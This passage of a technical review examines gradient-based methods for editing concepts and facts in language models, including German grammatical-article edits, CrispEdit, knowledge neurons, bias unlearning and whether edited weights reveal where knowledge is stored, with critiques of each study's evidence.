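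General ability changed little. GermanBERT scored 70.7 on SuperGLEBer, a German benchmark of 29 tasks, and 70.1 or 70.2 after each of the seven edits, all with a margin of error of 0.4. The drop was as large for edits that hardly moved any article as for the one that moved "des" by 3.70 points, so the strength of the edit doesn't explain it. EuroBERT lost more, falling from 68.3 to 67.0 after two of its edits. On some tasks that involve finding names in a text, the models returned no names before or after editing, probably because of a software conflict, so those tasks couldn't have revealed any damage.

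The edits affected ModernGBERT much more strongly. An edit from "der" to "dem", trained on the feminine dative, raised "dem" by 27 points in that case and by 7 points in the masculine nominative. Drechsel and colleagues did not run SuperGLEBer on ModernGBERT or Llama because it required too much computation, so ModernGBERT, which had the largest shifts, has no benchmark score.

They also noticed less spillover in Llama, the largest model, and tentatively suggest that larger models memorise less. But none of the Llama edits they list moved an article by more than 0.09 points in any of these contexts, so there was very little change that could spill over. And ModernGBERT, the second largest model, had plenty of spillover.

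### Does spillover mean memorisation?

Drechsel and colleagues conclude that rules alone can't explain how these models choose articles, and that memorised associations must play a part. Another explanation is that the feature captures the two words themselves. An edit would then have effects beyond its target even in a model that follows the grammar perfectly.

Imagine a model that identifies a noun's gender and case and looks up the article in the table above. Its score for article $w$ in grammatical context $c$ is

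$$z_w = T_{c,w} + b_w$$

where $T$ holds the grammar table and $b_w$ is a general preference for each article. This model has memorised no sentences and would handle a noun it had never seen, provided it could tell the gender and case. Now compute the gradient of $z_{\text{die}} - z_{\text{der}}$ and average it over equal numbers of feminine accusative and feminine genitive sentences. The slopes for $b_{\text{die}}$ and $b_{\text{der}}$ are +1 and −1, because these weights matter in every sentence. The slopes for the matching table entries are +½ and −½ in each of the two trained contexts, and zero elsewhere. Adding this average to the weights shifts the gap between "die" and "der" by 3 in the trained contexts and by 2 in all the others.

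So a model that follows rules can show strong spillover, with the largest effect in the trained context. This is also the usual pattern in the study. Leaving the model's prediction head out of the edits doesn't prevent this spillover, because the last transformer block can play the role of $b$ by pushing the final state towards any word's vector. The do-not-change examples don't prevent it either, because the edit is still one vector that acts in every context.

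The features do capture more than a swap between two words, though. If they captured only that, the three edits from "der" to "die" would affect the contexts in similar proportions. In GermanBERT, the edit trained on the feminine dative affected dative contexts eight times as much as genitive ones, whereas the edit trained on the genitive affected genitive contexts most. Some edits also changed articles outside the trained pair. Changing "die" to "der" for subjects made "des" more likely in the masculine genitive, which fits a general shift towards the masculine. But "des" also became more likely in the neuter genitive, where such a shift would not make it more likely.

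The edit from "der" to "des" trained on the masculine nominative raised the probability of "des" twice as much in the feminine genitive, a context it was trained to leave alone, as in the masculine nominative. The increase was also larger in the feminine genitive in five of the six models. This looks like strong evidence against rules, but there is a simpler explanation. In the feminine genitive, "des" has the right case and only the wrong gender, so its logit is probably closer to that of "der" before the edit. The same change in the gap between the logits then produces a larger change in probability. Reporting changes in this gap as well would separate the strength of the edit from how close the two logits were to begin with.

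For the study's second argument, Drechsel and colleagues took the 1,000 weights that each feature changes most and counted how many two features had in common. They report the highest overlap between two features for each model and pair of articles. Averaged over the six models, these overlaps ranged from 75% to 90%, depending on the pair of articles. In a control group of four features with different pairs, the highest overlap averaged 38.9%. Two random sets of 1,000 weights from GermanBERT would have practically none in common, so even the control features share many weights.

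Two features in the control group both change a feminine article into a neuter one, but with different words. One turns "die" into "das" in the accusative, and the other turns "der" into "dem" in the dative. If the most affected weights represented gender, these two features should share many of them. In GermanBERT, no two control features shared more than 27.4% of their top weights, so the largest weight changes follow the words more than the grammar. A model that had memorised its articles would produce this result, but so would a method that contrasts the logits of two particular words, because near the output the backward signal is the same for every sentence with that pair.

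Drechsel and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that their edit is a single direction and may miss rules that the model implements in a more distributed or context-dependent way. But they also argue that if models don't encode such a small and regular system as rules, they must memorise more complex grammar too. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. Invented nouns would be a more direct test, because a model can't have memorised which articles go with a noun that doesn't exist.

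The paper also notes that the effects are tiny by design, because the cap on damage rules out stronger edits. Results were less regular for GermanGPT-2 and Llama, the two models with an added classifier. The automatic labels for gender and case were right in about 82% of the 240 sentences checked by hand. Labelling errors can't easily explain the spillover between the uses of "der", since only four of the 73 cases of "der" checked actually belonged to one of its other uses. The labels are less reliable for the genitive "des", where seven of the 23 cases labelled masculine were neuter.

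### Damage that appears in longer answers

The German study measures probabilities at a single gap. Drechsel and Herbold acknowledge the same limit in their 2026 comparison, which measures an edit's effect on the target word but not on longer generated text. An edit acts at every position, and each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next. If an edit added a 0.5% chance of a serious error at each token, a one-word test would rarely reveal one, but only 37% of 200-token answers would be free of such errors.

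Research on editing facts shows how large this gap can be. In *CrispEdit*, Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) used a range of editing methods to give Llama-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 new answers to factual questions. Many earlier tests supplied the correct preceding words and stopped at the length of the correct answer, neither of which happens in ordinary use. When asked about the status of a Philippine bird, one edited model gave the intended answer, "endangered species", and then kept repeating it. A test that stopped after two words would have counted this as a success.

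Ikram and colleagues instead let the models write up to 40 tokens and had another language model judge the answers, counting repetition as an error. They also tested general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K consists of maths problems that the model solves in writing. These are the results for facts from the ZsRE question set, in per cent:

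| Version | New facts, with an instruction to answer | New facts, question only | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| UltraEdit | 20.0 | 22.7 | 69.3 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning left the model's multiple-choice score almost unchanged but lowered its instruction-following and maths scores by about a third. When the model received 3,000 facts in successive rounds of fine-tuning, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was still 68.8, but its score on GSM8K, a maths test, fell to 6.5. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss severe damage. A single gender edit may do much less harm than these thousands of factual edits. But a language modelling score based on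 single words can't rule out the same kind of harm, so a concept edit needs tests on full answers too.

### Moving the weights where it matters least

The contrastive mean is the steepest direction for a change of a given length, but the length of a change doesn't measure the damage it does. CrispEdit replaces length with an estimate of the damage. Suppose the loss on ordinary text depends on two weights, $a$ and $b$, as $\frac{1}{2}(100a^2 + 0.01b^2)$, and both start at zero. Raising $a$ by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while raising $b$ by 0.1 adds 0.00005. If the two weights are equally useful for the edit, it makes sense to keep $a$ fixed and move $b$ further.

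The difference between the two weights is one of curvature. For a change $v$ to all the weights, starting from a point where the loss is at a minimum, the loss on ordinary text rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top H v$$

where the matrix $H$ contains the curvature in every direction. In large networks, the loss typically curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most others. Ikram and colleagues estimate the curvature on Wikipedia text and rule out the sharpest directions, which together account for a set share of the total curvature, such as 70%. They then fine-tune the model on the new facts, but at each step they remove from the gradient any part that lies in a forbidden direction.

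There were two obstacles to using the formula. First, it assumes the model is at a minimum of the loss, and training usually stops before the model reaches one. Ikram and colleagues therefore measure the change in the loss with a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part that is linear in the model's outputs. This measure has zero slope at the starting weights, even if training hasn't finished. It leads to a related matrix, $G$, in which a direction has no curvature if moving along it doesn't change the outputs on the reference texts.

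The other obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which would have $10^{16}$ entries for a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. An approximation called K-FAC builds it from two much smaller matrices, which have $2 \times 10^8$ entries in total. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the backward signals. They can be computed once and reused for many later edits. In a small image classifier, where Ikram and colleagues could compute the exact curvature, the approximation preserved the old skill nearly as well as the exact version.

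AlphaEdit is stricter, allowing only changes that preserve a layer's output on the reference texts, even where a different output would not affect the final prediction. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, every change that meets this condition exactly also has zero curvature under their measure, so their method allows at least as wide a range of changes. In practice, AlphaEdit has to relax its condition for the edits to work, and Ikram and colleagues blame this for the damage shown in the table. AlphaEdit also took more than seven hours, compared with four minutes for CrispEdit, not counting the time to compute the curvature.

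CrispEdit did not score highest in every comparison. On another set of facts, WikiBigEdit, the edited model answered only 28.4% of questions correctly with CrispEdit when given only the question, compared with 73.9% with AlphaEdit. When the prompt included an instruction to answer, CrispEdit scored higher, at 77.0% against 72.9%. CrispEdit also preserved general ability far more consistently, and needed as few as 100 reference texts to do so.

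### Keeping successive edits apart

An older method, *O-Edit* (Cai and Cao, 2024), aims to reduce interference between edits. It builds on MEMIT, which stores facts by changing feedforward matrices. MEMIT works well for a few facts, but later changes gradually overwrite earlier ones. O-Edit therefore steers each new change away from the main directions of previous changes. It also avoids the main directions of gradients computed on Wikipedia text, which stand in for what the model already knows.

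The stricter version, O-Edit+, subtracts the overlap from the new edit. If an earlier edit changed two weights by (1, 0) and the new one would change them by (3, 4), O-Edit+ reduces the new edit to (0, 4).

Cai and Cao made 1,500 successive edits to Mistral-7B and averaged three scores: success on the edited facts, success on paraphrases, and stability on unrelated facts. MEMIT scored 0.10, O-Edit 0.34 and O-Edit+ 0.52. Removing parts of an edit also makes it smaller, which could have explained the gain. To test this, they shrank MEMIT's edits to about the same total size in four other ways, such as scaling them down or deleting random entries. These versions scored only 0.11 to 0.13, so the gain came from the choice of which directions to remove. Even with O-Edit+, performance declined as edits accumulated.

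Neither paper applies its method to concept features. Cai and Cao edited only facts, as did Ikram and colleagues in their language models, though the latter mention safety, personal style and interpretability as future uses. Both ideas would be easy to try on a contrastive mean. Projecting the mean onto the low-curvature directions gives the steepest edit that stays within them. But CrispEdit takes many small steps and corrects each one. A concept edit is usually a single long step, so the curvature at the starting point may be a poor guide.

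Protecting general text would not necessarily stop spillover, since ordinary Wikipedia sentences may say little about one particular use of "der". For that, the related concept has to be among the things the edit must preserve. Let $\bar g_{\text{gen}}$ be the average gradient of the gap between "die" and "der" in the feminine genitive, and $\bar g_{\text{dat}}$ the same average in the feminine dative. The edit

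$$v = \bar g_{\text{gen}} - \frac{\bar g_{\text{gen}} \cdot \bar g_{\text{dat}}}{\|\bar g_{\text{dat}}\|^2}\,\bar g_{\text{dat}}$$

favours "die" in the genitive and, for small steps, leaves the average gap in the dative unchanged. It would also be a better test of how the model handles grammar. If $v$ still changed the genitive at a reasonable strength, the model would have at least some separate machinery for the two uses of "der", however much the original edit spilled over.

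## Do the edited weights show where a concept is stored?

A gradient feature assigns a number to every weight it covers, so one can list the 1,000 weights that a gender feature changes most. This list does not necessarily show where the model stores the link between names and pronouns. The gradient can be large at these weights, and changing them can change the pronoun, even if the model does not store the link there.

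### A large gradient at an empty weight

Imagine a model that knows 50 women's names and 50 men's names. It computes its preference for "she" over "he" as

$$z_{\text{she}} - z_{\text{he}} = s\,t_{\text{name}} + k$$

There is one weight $t$ for each name, +1 for women and −1 for men. The weight $s$ is 1 and the weight $k$ is 0. Now average the slopes of this gap over equally many sentences for each name, which gives the contrastive mean apart from its sign:

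| Weight | Value | Slope of the average gap | Effect of setting the weight to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 0 | 1 | None |
| $s$ | 1 | 0 | The model can't tell women's names from men's |
| $t_{\text{Alice}}$ | 1 | 0.01 | The model no longer knows which pronoun goes with Alice |

The weight $k$ can't hold any knowledge about names, because it is zero and the model would work equally well without it. Yet it has by far the largest slope, and raising it makes "she" more likely in every sentence. In a real transformer, the weights in the last block can likewise have the largest slopes without storing the concept, as they could in the toy model of German grammar.

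Removing a weight is a better test of storage than editing it, but removal can mislead too. Setting $s$ to zero destroys the distinction for all 100 names, although $s$ contains no information about any of them. Only removing $t_{\text{Alice}}$ does damage confined to Alice. A convincing test of storage therefore has to measure what else the removal breaks.

The result also depends on which gap we average. If we take the gap in favour of the correct pronoun, rather than always in favour of "she", the slopes for $k$ cancel between women and men, the slope for $s$ becomes 1, and the slopes for the names keep their size of 0.01. In the ideal case described earlier, this second average is GRADIEND's extra vector $b_d$, apart from its sign. The vector $w_d$, which matches the contrastive mean, points to the empty weight instead.

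### Knowledge neurons

Researchers hoped to find knowledge at particular places in a model before GRADIEND. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the parts of BERT that express single facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They examined the 3,072 numbers, which they call neurons, between the two matrices of each feedforward layer.

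The plain slope is a poor guide here. If a neuron is already active enough to make BERT certain of "Dublin", changing it slightly does nothing and its slope is near zero. Dai and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes while the neuron's value rises from zero to its actual value $\bar w$:

$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

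Here $P$ is the probability of the correct answer, and in practice a sum over 20 steps approximates the integral. Because the formula varies only one neuron, the integral is exactly $P(\bar w) - P(0)$, the probability lost by switching that neuron off. The score therefore measures the effect of removing the neuron, even though it is written in terms of gradients. The empty weight $k$ would score zero on the same kind of test.

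For each fact, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" kept the neurons whose attribution scores were at least a fifth of the maximum on most of the differently worded prompts for that fact. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top blocks. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no neurons.

Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their values raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for their high activation values had almost no effect. The drop partly follows from how the neurons were selected, since the score already measures what happens when a neuron is switched off. The increase from doubling doesn't follow in the same way. Neither does the result of a test on web text, where the neurons were more active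 in sentences that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin than in sentences that mentioned only Ireland.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote facts. In the output weights of the chosen neurons, they subtracted the vector of the old answer and added eight times the vector of the new one. This made the new answer BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, while editing the same number of random neurons never did. But the edit only requires neurons that are active on the prompt, because active neurons pass on whatever vector their output weights contain. Most of the random neurons were probably inactive. A stricter comparison would use neurons that are equally active but have low scores.

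Their attempt to erase whole relations comes closer to testing where a concept is stored, because they also measured the damage to other relations. For each relation, they set the output weights of 20 neurons to zero. When they did this for places of birth, BERT's perplexity doubled on that relation and rose by 1% on others. The edit for places of work was less selective, raising perplexity by 141% on that relation and 10% on others.

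A reply, *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), applied the method to grammar. It located the grammatical number of determiners (the difference between "this" and "these") in two neurons, according to a summary on a University of Toronto website. Editing the neurons shifted the probabilities, but often too little to change which word the model preferred. The same is true of many facts. For example, a 29% fall would lower a probability of 0.90 to 0.64, and the model would still give the same answer. The reply concludes that if the size of the shift measures how much knowledge the neurons hold, we can't say the knowledge is stored there.

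### Choosing which weights to change

In *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023) edited weights instead of neurons and targeted bias instead of facts. Their method, partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU), uses 240 pairs of sentences about people in various occupations, such as "The surgeon could not operate on ___ patient". The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the pronoun is male or female. They computed the gradient of each pronoun's probability and split it into pieces that match the rows or columns of the model's weight matrices. In BERT, one way of splitting gives about 114,000 groups of weights.

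PCGU ranks the groups by the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It treats the groups where the gradients differ most in direction as the most important for the bias. It then changes only those top groups, making the pronoun that fits the stereotype less likely.

This ranking also depends on the probabilities of words other than the two pronouns. If "his" and "her" were the only possible words, their gradients would be exact opposites in every group, as they were for "he" and "she", and the groups could not be ranked. The surgeon sentence is close to this case, with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.07. But in "The professor had to write ___ keynote", BERT assigns 88% of the probability to "a" and "the". The gradients for "his" and "her" then share a large component that raises the probability of both pronouns at the expense of the articles. A low cosine indicates that a group matters more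 for the choice between the pronouns than for whether a pronoun appears.

Yu and colleagues compared PCGU with the same procedure applied to all weights. Each cell gives the StereoSet stereotype score (ideally 50), then the language modelling score (ideally 100):

| Model | Unedited | Selected groups only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 56.9 / 87.3 | 53.4 / 83.7 | 51.3 / 59.6 |
| BERT, uncased | 51.4 / 77.2 | 49.6 / 76.8 | 48.5 / 65.1 |
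| RoBERTa | 62.5 / 91.7 | 57.0 / 83.9 | 54.2 / 68.3 |
| ALBERT | 50.0 / 56.7 | 48.1 / 53.7 | 48.4 / 44.5 |

Restricting the update protected the model's general ability, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that not all weights contribute equally to bias. But for cased BERT the restricted version changed only 3,000 groups, under 3% of the total, and a smaller change would probably do less damage wherever it was made. To test for this, one could update 3,000 groups picked at random. Yu and colleagues tried something similar with individual weights picked at random, and found that it behaved much like updating everything. That favours their ranking, but they give no figures and say that firm conclusions would need a better experiment.

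They also noticed that training on gender and occupation changed the scores for race and religion. They suggest that different biases may share weights, but the changes could equally be noise. *SIMU* (2025), a later paper on making models forget, notes that most work of this kind used masked models such as BERT, so it is largely unknown whether the methods work on next-word models.

### Editing works in places where the fact isn't

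The main objection to reading storage off edits comes from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They began with causal tracing, which looks for a fact in a model's activations. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model they traced assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" cut this to 0.001. Causal tracing then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the answer comes back:

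$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

An effect of 1 means the activations copied from those layers are enough to recover the answer. Early and middle layers had the largest effects on average, which is why the ROME editing method writes a new fact into one feedforward matrix in that range.

Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, edited each with ROME at several layers, and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer. If edits worked best where a fact was stored, the two should be positively correlated across facts. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME usually edits, and near zero at most other layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and the related method MEMIT edit, yet the edits still worked.

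The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. These figures are less informative than they appear, because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. In a more informative second set of experiments, Hase and colleagues used four editing methods and tried erasing and strengthening true facts as well as inserting false ones. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. This held even for a task designed to match causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

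They attribute this to information building up gradually across layers, so that an edit to one layer can override what others have contributed. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They tested only short English prompts about facts, on two models with at most 6 billion weights, and caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where information is stored and finding the best place to intervene are different questions. Gradient features address the second. A parameter gradient describes how the output responds when the weights change, so it can be a good guide to which weights to edit even if it doesn't show where a concept is stored. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports a related result, that gradient-based methods were better at identifying in advance some of the components that would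 matter after further training changed the weights.

### Random places and planted knowledge

Comparing an edit with one at a random location can also mislead if the edits are weak. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) re-examined a claim that truthfulness sits in certain attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. With a simple steering rule, editing the 16 heads thought to matter had a very different effect from editing 16 random ones. The paper then searched for the best possible edit to each set. At the supposed truthfulness heads, the best edit worked about as well as retraining the whole model. That result alone would have seemed excellent evidence that truthfulness is stored there, but the best edits at random heads often worked just as well.

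The same doubt applies to knowledge neurons and PCGU, where the comparisons used one fixed kind of edit. Dai and colleagues' rule failed to insert a new fact when applied to random neurons, but no one optimised the edit for those neurons.

Knowing where a fact is stored may still help in making an edit last. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the layers in which a model looks up a fact from the later layers that turn it into an answer. Editing the later layers may change the answer but leave the fact in the residual stream, where an attacker might still extract it. The paper therefore hypothesises that a lasting edit should act at the lookup stage. This is compatible with the results of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether the model gave the new answer, not whether the old one could still be recovered.

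None of these studies used a model in which it was already known where the concept is stored. *LACUNA* (2026) argues that using one attribution method's locations to score other methods is circular, because it measures only whether two methods agree. Its testbed fixes which parameters will hold a piece of knowledge before the model is trained on the data. Researchers could train a gender feature on a model built this way and count how many of the feature's top 1,000 weights are among the chosen parameters.

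### The best layer for detecting and the best for editing

Drechsel and Herbold's 2026 comparison shows the same split between finding and changing, this time for concepts. Detection clearly improved when it used only the best single layer instead of all layers. Drechsel and Herbold made the same comparison for interventions:

| Method | Cases in which the single layer gave the stronger intervention | Average change in intervention score |
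|---|---|---|
| SAE | 30.9% | −0.020 |
| CAA | 32.1% | −0.028 |
| CGA | 56.7% | +0.013 |
| CAGA | 78.9% | +0.072 |
| All four | 52.6% | +0.014 |

A score of 0.01 means that the intervention changed the target word's probability by one percentage point on average. For CGA, the only one of the four methods that edits weights, editing only the layer that detects best works barely better than editing the whole network. CAGA gains the most from using only that layer, and it loses most of its advantage over CAA when applied to the whole network. CAA and SAEs usually do worse when limited to the single layer.

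But the layer in this comparison was the best one for detection, and another single layer might have given stronger interventions than either option. Drechsel and Herbold checked every layer only for the two smallest models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2. In those models, layers that detected a concept well didn't necessarily change it well. So a block's high detection score is not a reason to think that it contains the weights to edit.

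### Comparing 45 features in one model

Comparing many features might reveal which concepts a model treats alike, even if a single feature can't show where a concept is stored. In their paper on the software package, Drechsel and Herbold trained 45 pairwise GRADIEND features on a multilingual version of BERT, covering English gender, race, religion, sentiment, English pronouns and German articles. They took the 1,000 weights each feature changes most, computed the share that each pair of features has in common, and averaged it over three training runs.

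The weights for related features often overlapped. German features that swap the same two articles shared especially many weights, in line with the earlier study of German. Features from different families generally shared fewer, but race and religion overlapped more than most.

It is hard to say how much overlap is surprising. Comparing with random sets of weights isn't enough, because some weights may have large gradients whatever the words. A fairer baseline would be a feature for an arbitrary pair of words, such as "table" and "window", in the same model. Shared data may also add to the overlap, since the race and religion sentences in the original GRADIEND experiments came from the same source, while the gender sentences came from a different one.

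The second comparison, cross-encoding, uses the encoders instead of the weights. It asks what a feature's encoder outputs for examples of a concept it was never trained on. For a class $i$, such as Muslim, one takes all the features that have this class at one end, here Christian/Muslim and Jewish/Muslim, and turns them so that "Muslim" is positive. One then feeds them gradients from examples of another class $j$, such as Asian, and averages the outputs:

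$$M_{i,j} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_i|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}_i} \text{sign}_G(i)\,\mu_G(j)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}_i$ is the set of features that include class $i$, $\mu_G(j)$ is the average output of feature $G$ for examples of class $j$, and the sign orients the feature towards class $i$.

In the resulting matrix, "Muslim" is positively associated with "Asian" and "Black" and negatively with "White". It is also the only religion clearly associated with negative sentiment. "Christian" and "Jewish" are more closely associated with "White". Drechsel and Herbold suggest that the model may represent "Muslim" in a racialised and comparatively negative way. The matrix also associates English "he" and "she" with masculine and feminine German articles in some grammatical cases.

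Some of these findings are the same result stated in different ways. Every religion feature counts positively for one of its two classes and negatively for the other by the same amount, so the three religions' values in each column must add up to zero. Suppose "White" examples score 0.6 towards Christian on the Christian/Muslim feature, 0.4 towards Jewish on the Jewish/Muslim feature, and 0 on the Christian/Jewish feature. The matrix then shows −0.5 for Muslim, +0.3 for Christian and +0.2 for Jewish. If "Muslim" is negative in the "White" column, at least one of the other two must be positive.

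A feature also assigns a position to examples from outside its two classes, as the Black/White feature did with Asian texts. "Asian" examples may fall on the Muslim side because they are related to Muslims, or only because they differ from the Christian and Jewish examples.

The values varied little between training runs, and Drechsel and Herbold repeated the analysis on a small next-word model, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion weights. Neither check distinguishes a real association from one that any feature would produce. Because they ran no null controls, such as features trained on meaningless classes, Drechsel and Herbold present the associations as hypotheses. Even a confirmed association would describe how the encoders respond to examples and would not show where in the model it comes from.

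### Splitting the weights first

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights rather than a named concept. It splits a weight matrix into simple components, much as an SAE splits activations, and researchers then work out what each component does. Each component is an outer product $u_c v_c^\top$. It multiplies $u_c$ by the dot product of the input with $v_c$ and adds the result to the output.

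A matrix has many such decompositions. The two-by-two identity matrix, for example, splits into one component for each axis, but also into components for any other pair of perpendicular directions. "The component that stores gender" therefore means nothing until there is a reason to prefer one split. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, take that reason from the activations. Their method, ASPD, learns a sparse code like an SAE's, in which each entry also switches one weight component on or off. The code has to rebuild the model's activations, and the components that are switched on have to reproduce the matrix's output $y$:

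$$\|y - \hat y\|^2 + \lambda\,\|r - \hat r\|^2, \qquad \hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$$

where $x$ is the matrix's input, $r$ the activation from which the code is computed, $\hat r$ its reconstruction, and $g_c$ is 1 if component $c$ is on and 0 otherwise. About 32 components are on for each token, out of 24,576 or 36,864.

To see whether the components can be edited separately, Cao and colleagues trained an independent SAE on the output of one matrix in each of three models. They picked a target feature from this SAE, estimated which components affect it most, and deleted between 1 and 50 of them from the weights. Then they divided the change in the target feature by the change in all other features, and compared the result with deleting equally many random components. A value of 1 means no better than random:

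| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| PD Transcoder, a simpler variant | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD, an earlier decomposition | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD reached 11.1 times the random result on Qwen-3-8B when it targeted several features at once. The test picks components for their effect on the target, but that selection alone doesn't explain the result, because VPD's components went through the same selection and did no better than random ones. The way a method splits the matrix therefore makes a difference.

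Unlike most of the earlier evidence, this test removes weights instead of adjusting them, and it measures what else changes. The removals were still far from selective. On Qwen-3-8B, the change in the other features was about 19 times the change in the target. The targets were also SAE features at the output of the edited matrix, not concepts such as gender in the model's final predictions.

Cao and colleagues come closer to linking weights to behaviour in GPT-2, where they split all 72 weight matrices of the transformer blocks into components. They studied the puzzle about Carl and Maria at the consulate, in which the model must avoid repeating "Carl". Earlier research had found an attention head that attends to the repeated name and helps later heads avoid it. Deleting one pair of components from this head strongly suppressed that attention. Other components were less specific than hoped.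 For example, one responds to a token that follows any name, not just "John".

Gradient features could be combined with decomposition to rank components by how much the link between names and pronouns depends on them. Let $G$ be the gradient of the average gap in favour of the correct pronoun with respect to one weight matrix. Subtracting a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of component $c$ from the weights changes that gap by about $-\varepsilon\,u_c^\top G\,v_c$. An empty weight like $k$ would drop out of the ranking because there is nothing to subtract. One could then delete the top components completely and check whether the model still tells Alice from Carl, whether it still handles other pronouns, and whether deleting the same number of random components does the same damage.

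## Can gradients capture behaviour that is not a choice between two words?

A gender feature can be defined by the contrast between "she" and "he", but behaviours such as answering in bulleted lists or asking for clarification have no such pair of words. A list can begin with the first token of an answer or after three paragraphs, and a request for clarification can begin with "Please", "Which" or "Could". A contrast between two target words would capture at most one way of starting.

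Activation methods have a similar difficulty. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that open-ended text has no single token at which to build a steering direction. It considers three options: the position before the answer begins, the answer's last token, and an average over all the answer's tokens. Parameter gradients don't require this choice. The loss of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' losses, and the same weights act at every position, so backpropagation gives one gradient for an answer of any length.

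As with edits to facts, success on short answers doesn't guarantee success on long ones. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared activation steering on multiple-choice questions and in free text. Steering could raise or lower sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, moving the average score from 2.29 up to 2.77 or down to 1.35. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way the researchers steered. Some steered answers from Llama 3.1 never ended.

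### From words to phrases

The simplest extension is to contrast two longer continuations of the same text. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, do this with examples such as "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall", followed by either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". For a prompt $x$ with continuations $y_+$ and $y_-$ of $T_+$ and $T_-$ tokens, they compute

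$$\phi = \frac{1}{T_+}\log p(y_+ \mid x) - \frac{1}{T_-}\log p(y_- \mid x)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long continuation from counting more than a short one. The method takes the gradient of $\phi$ for each example, scales it to length 1 and averages the results.

If both continuations are single tokens, $\phi$ is the difference between two logits, as before. With longer continuations, the model conditions on different text for each one after the first token, so the logits of the other tokens in the vocabulary no longer cancel. Part of the gradient for the giraffe example concerns which word follows "striding", which has little to do with giraffes in general. Averaging over many examples has to remove this part.

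Dixon and colleagues use the resulting direction to estimate how much training on each of their example texts would raise $\phi$, and then steer activations towards the most influential texts. They don't add the direction to the weights. Their method still requires someone to name the concept and write both continuations.

### Sorting gradients without labels

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) starts with a model fine-tuned on many kinds of task and looks for directions that the gradients of similar training documents share. It does not require a named concept or pairs.

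The first step is to compute one gradient per document, using the loss on the whole response. Rosser used Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 instructions and responses with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. Each gradient therefore covers only 2.2 million trainable weights, compared with about 4 billion weights in the model.

The second step rescales the gradients, because the directions of sharpest curvature would otherwise dominate the analysis. Rosser uses EKFAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation behind CrispEdit, to estimate the curvature $\lambda$ in each direction, then divides the gradient's component in that direction by roughly $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For example, components of 10 and 0.1 in directions with curvatures of 100 and 0.01 both become 1. Rosser also keeps only the top 50 directions for each of the 136 add-on matrices, which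 reduces every gradient to 6,800 numbers.

In the third step, sparse dictionary learning does to gradients roughly what an SAE does to activations. After scaling each gradient $\hat g_i$ to length 1, it approximates it as a combination of a few shared directions $d_j$, which Rosser calls atoms:

$$\hat g_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{500} a_{ij}\, d_j$$

A penalty makes most of the coefficients $a_{ij}$ zero, and it needs tuning. At the chosen setting, a typical atom covered about 100 documents. With a tenth of that penalty, it covered about 2,500, half the dataset, and with ten times the penalty, no atoms were left.

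The fourth step gives each atom a coherence score, the average cosine similarity between the original gradients of the 20 documents that use it most. Finally, reversing the projection turns an atom back into a weight change $v_j$, which one can add to or subtract from the trainable weights at any strength.

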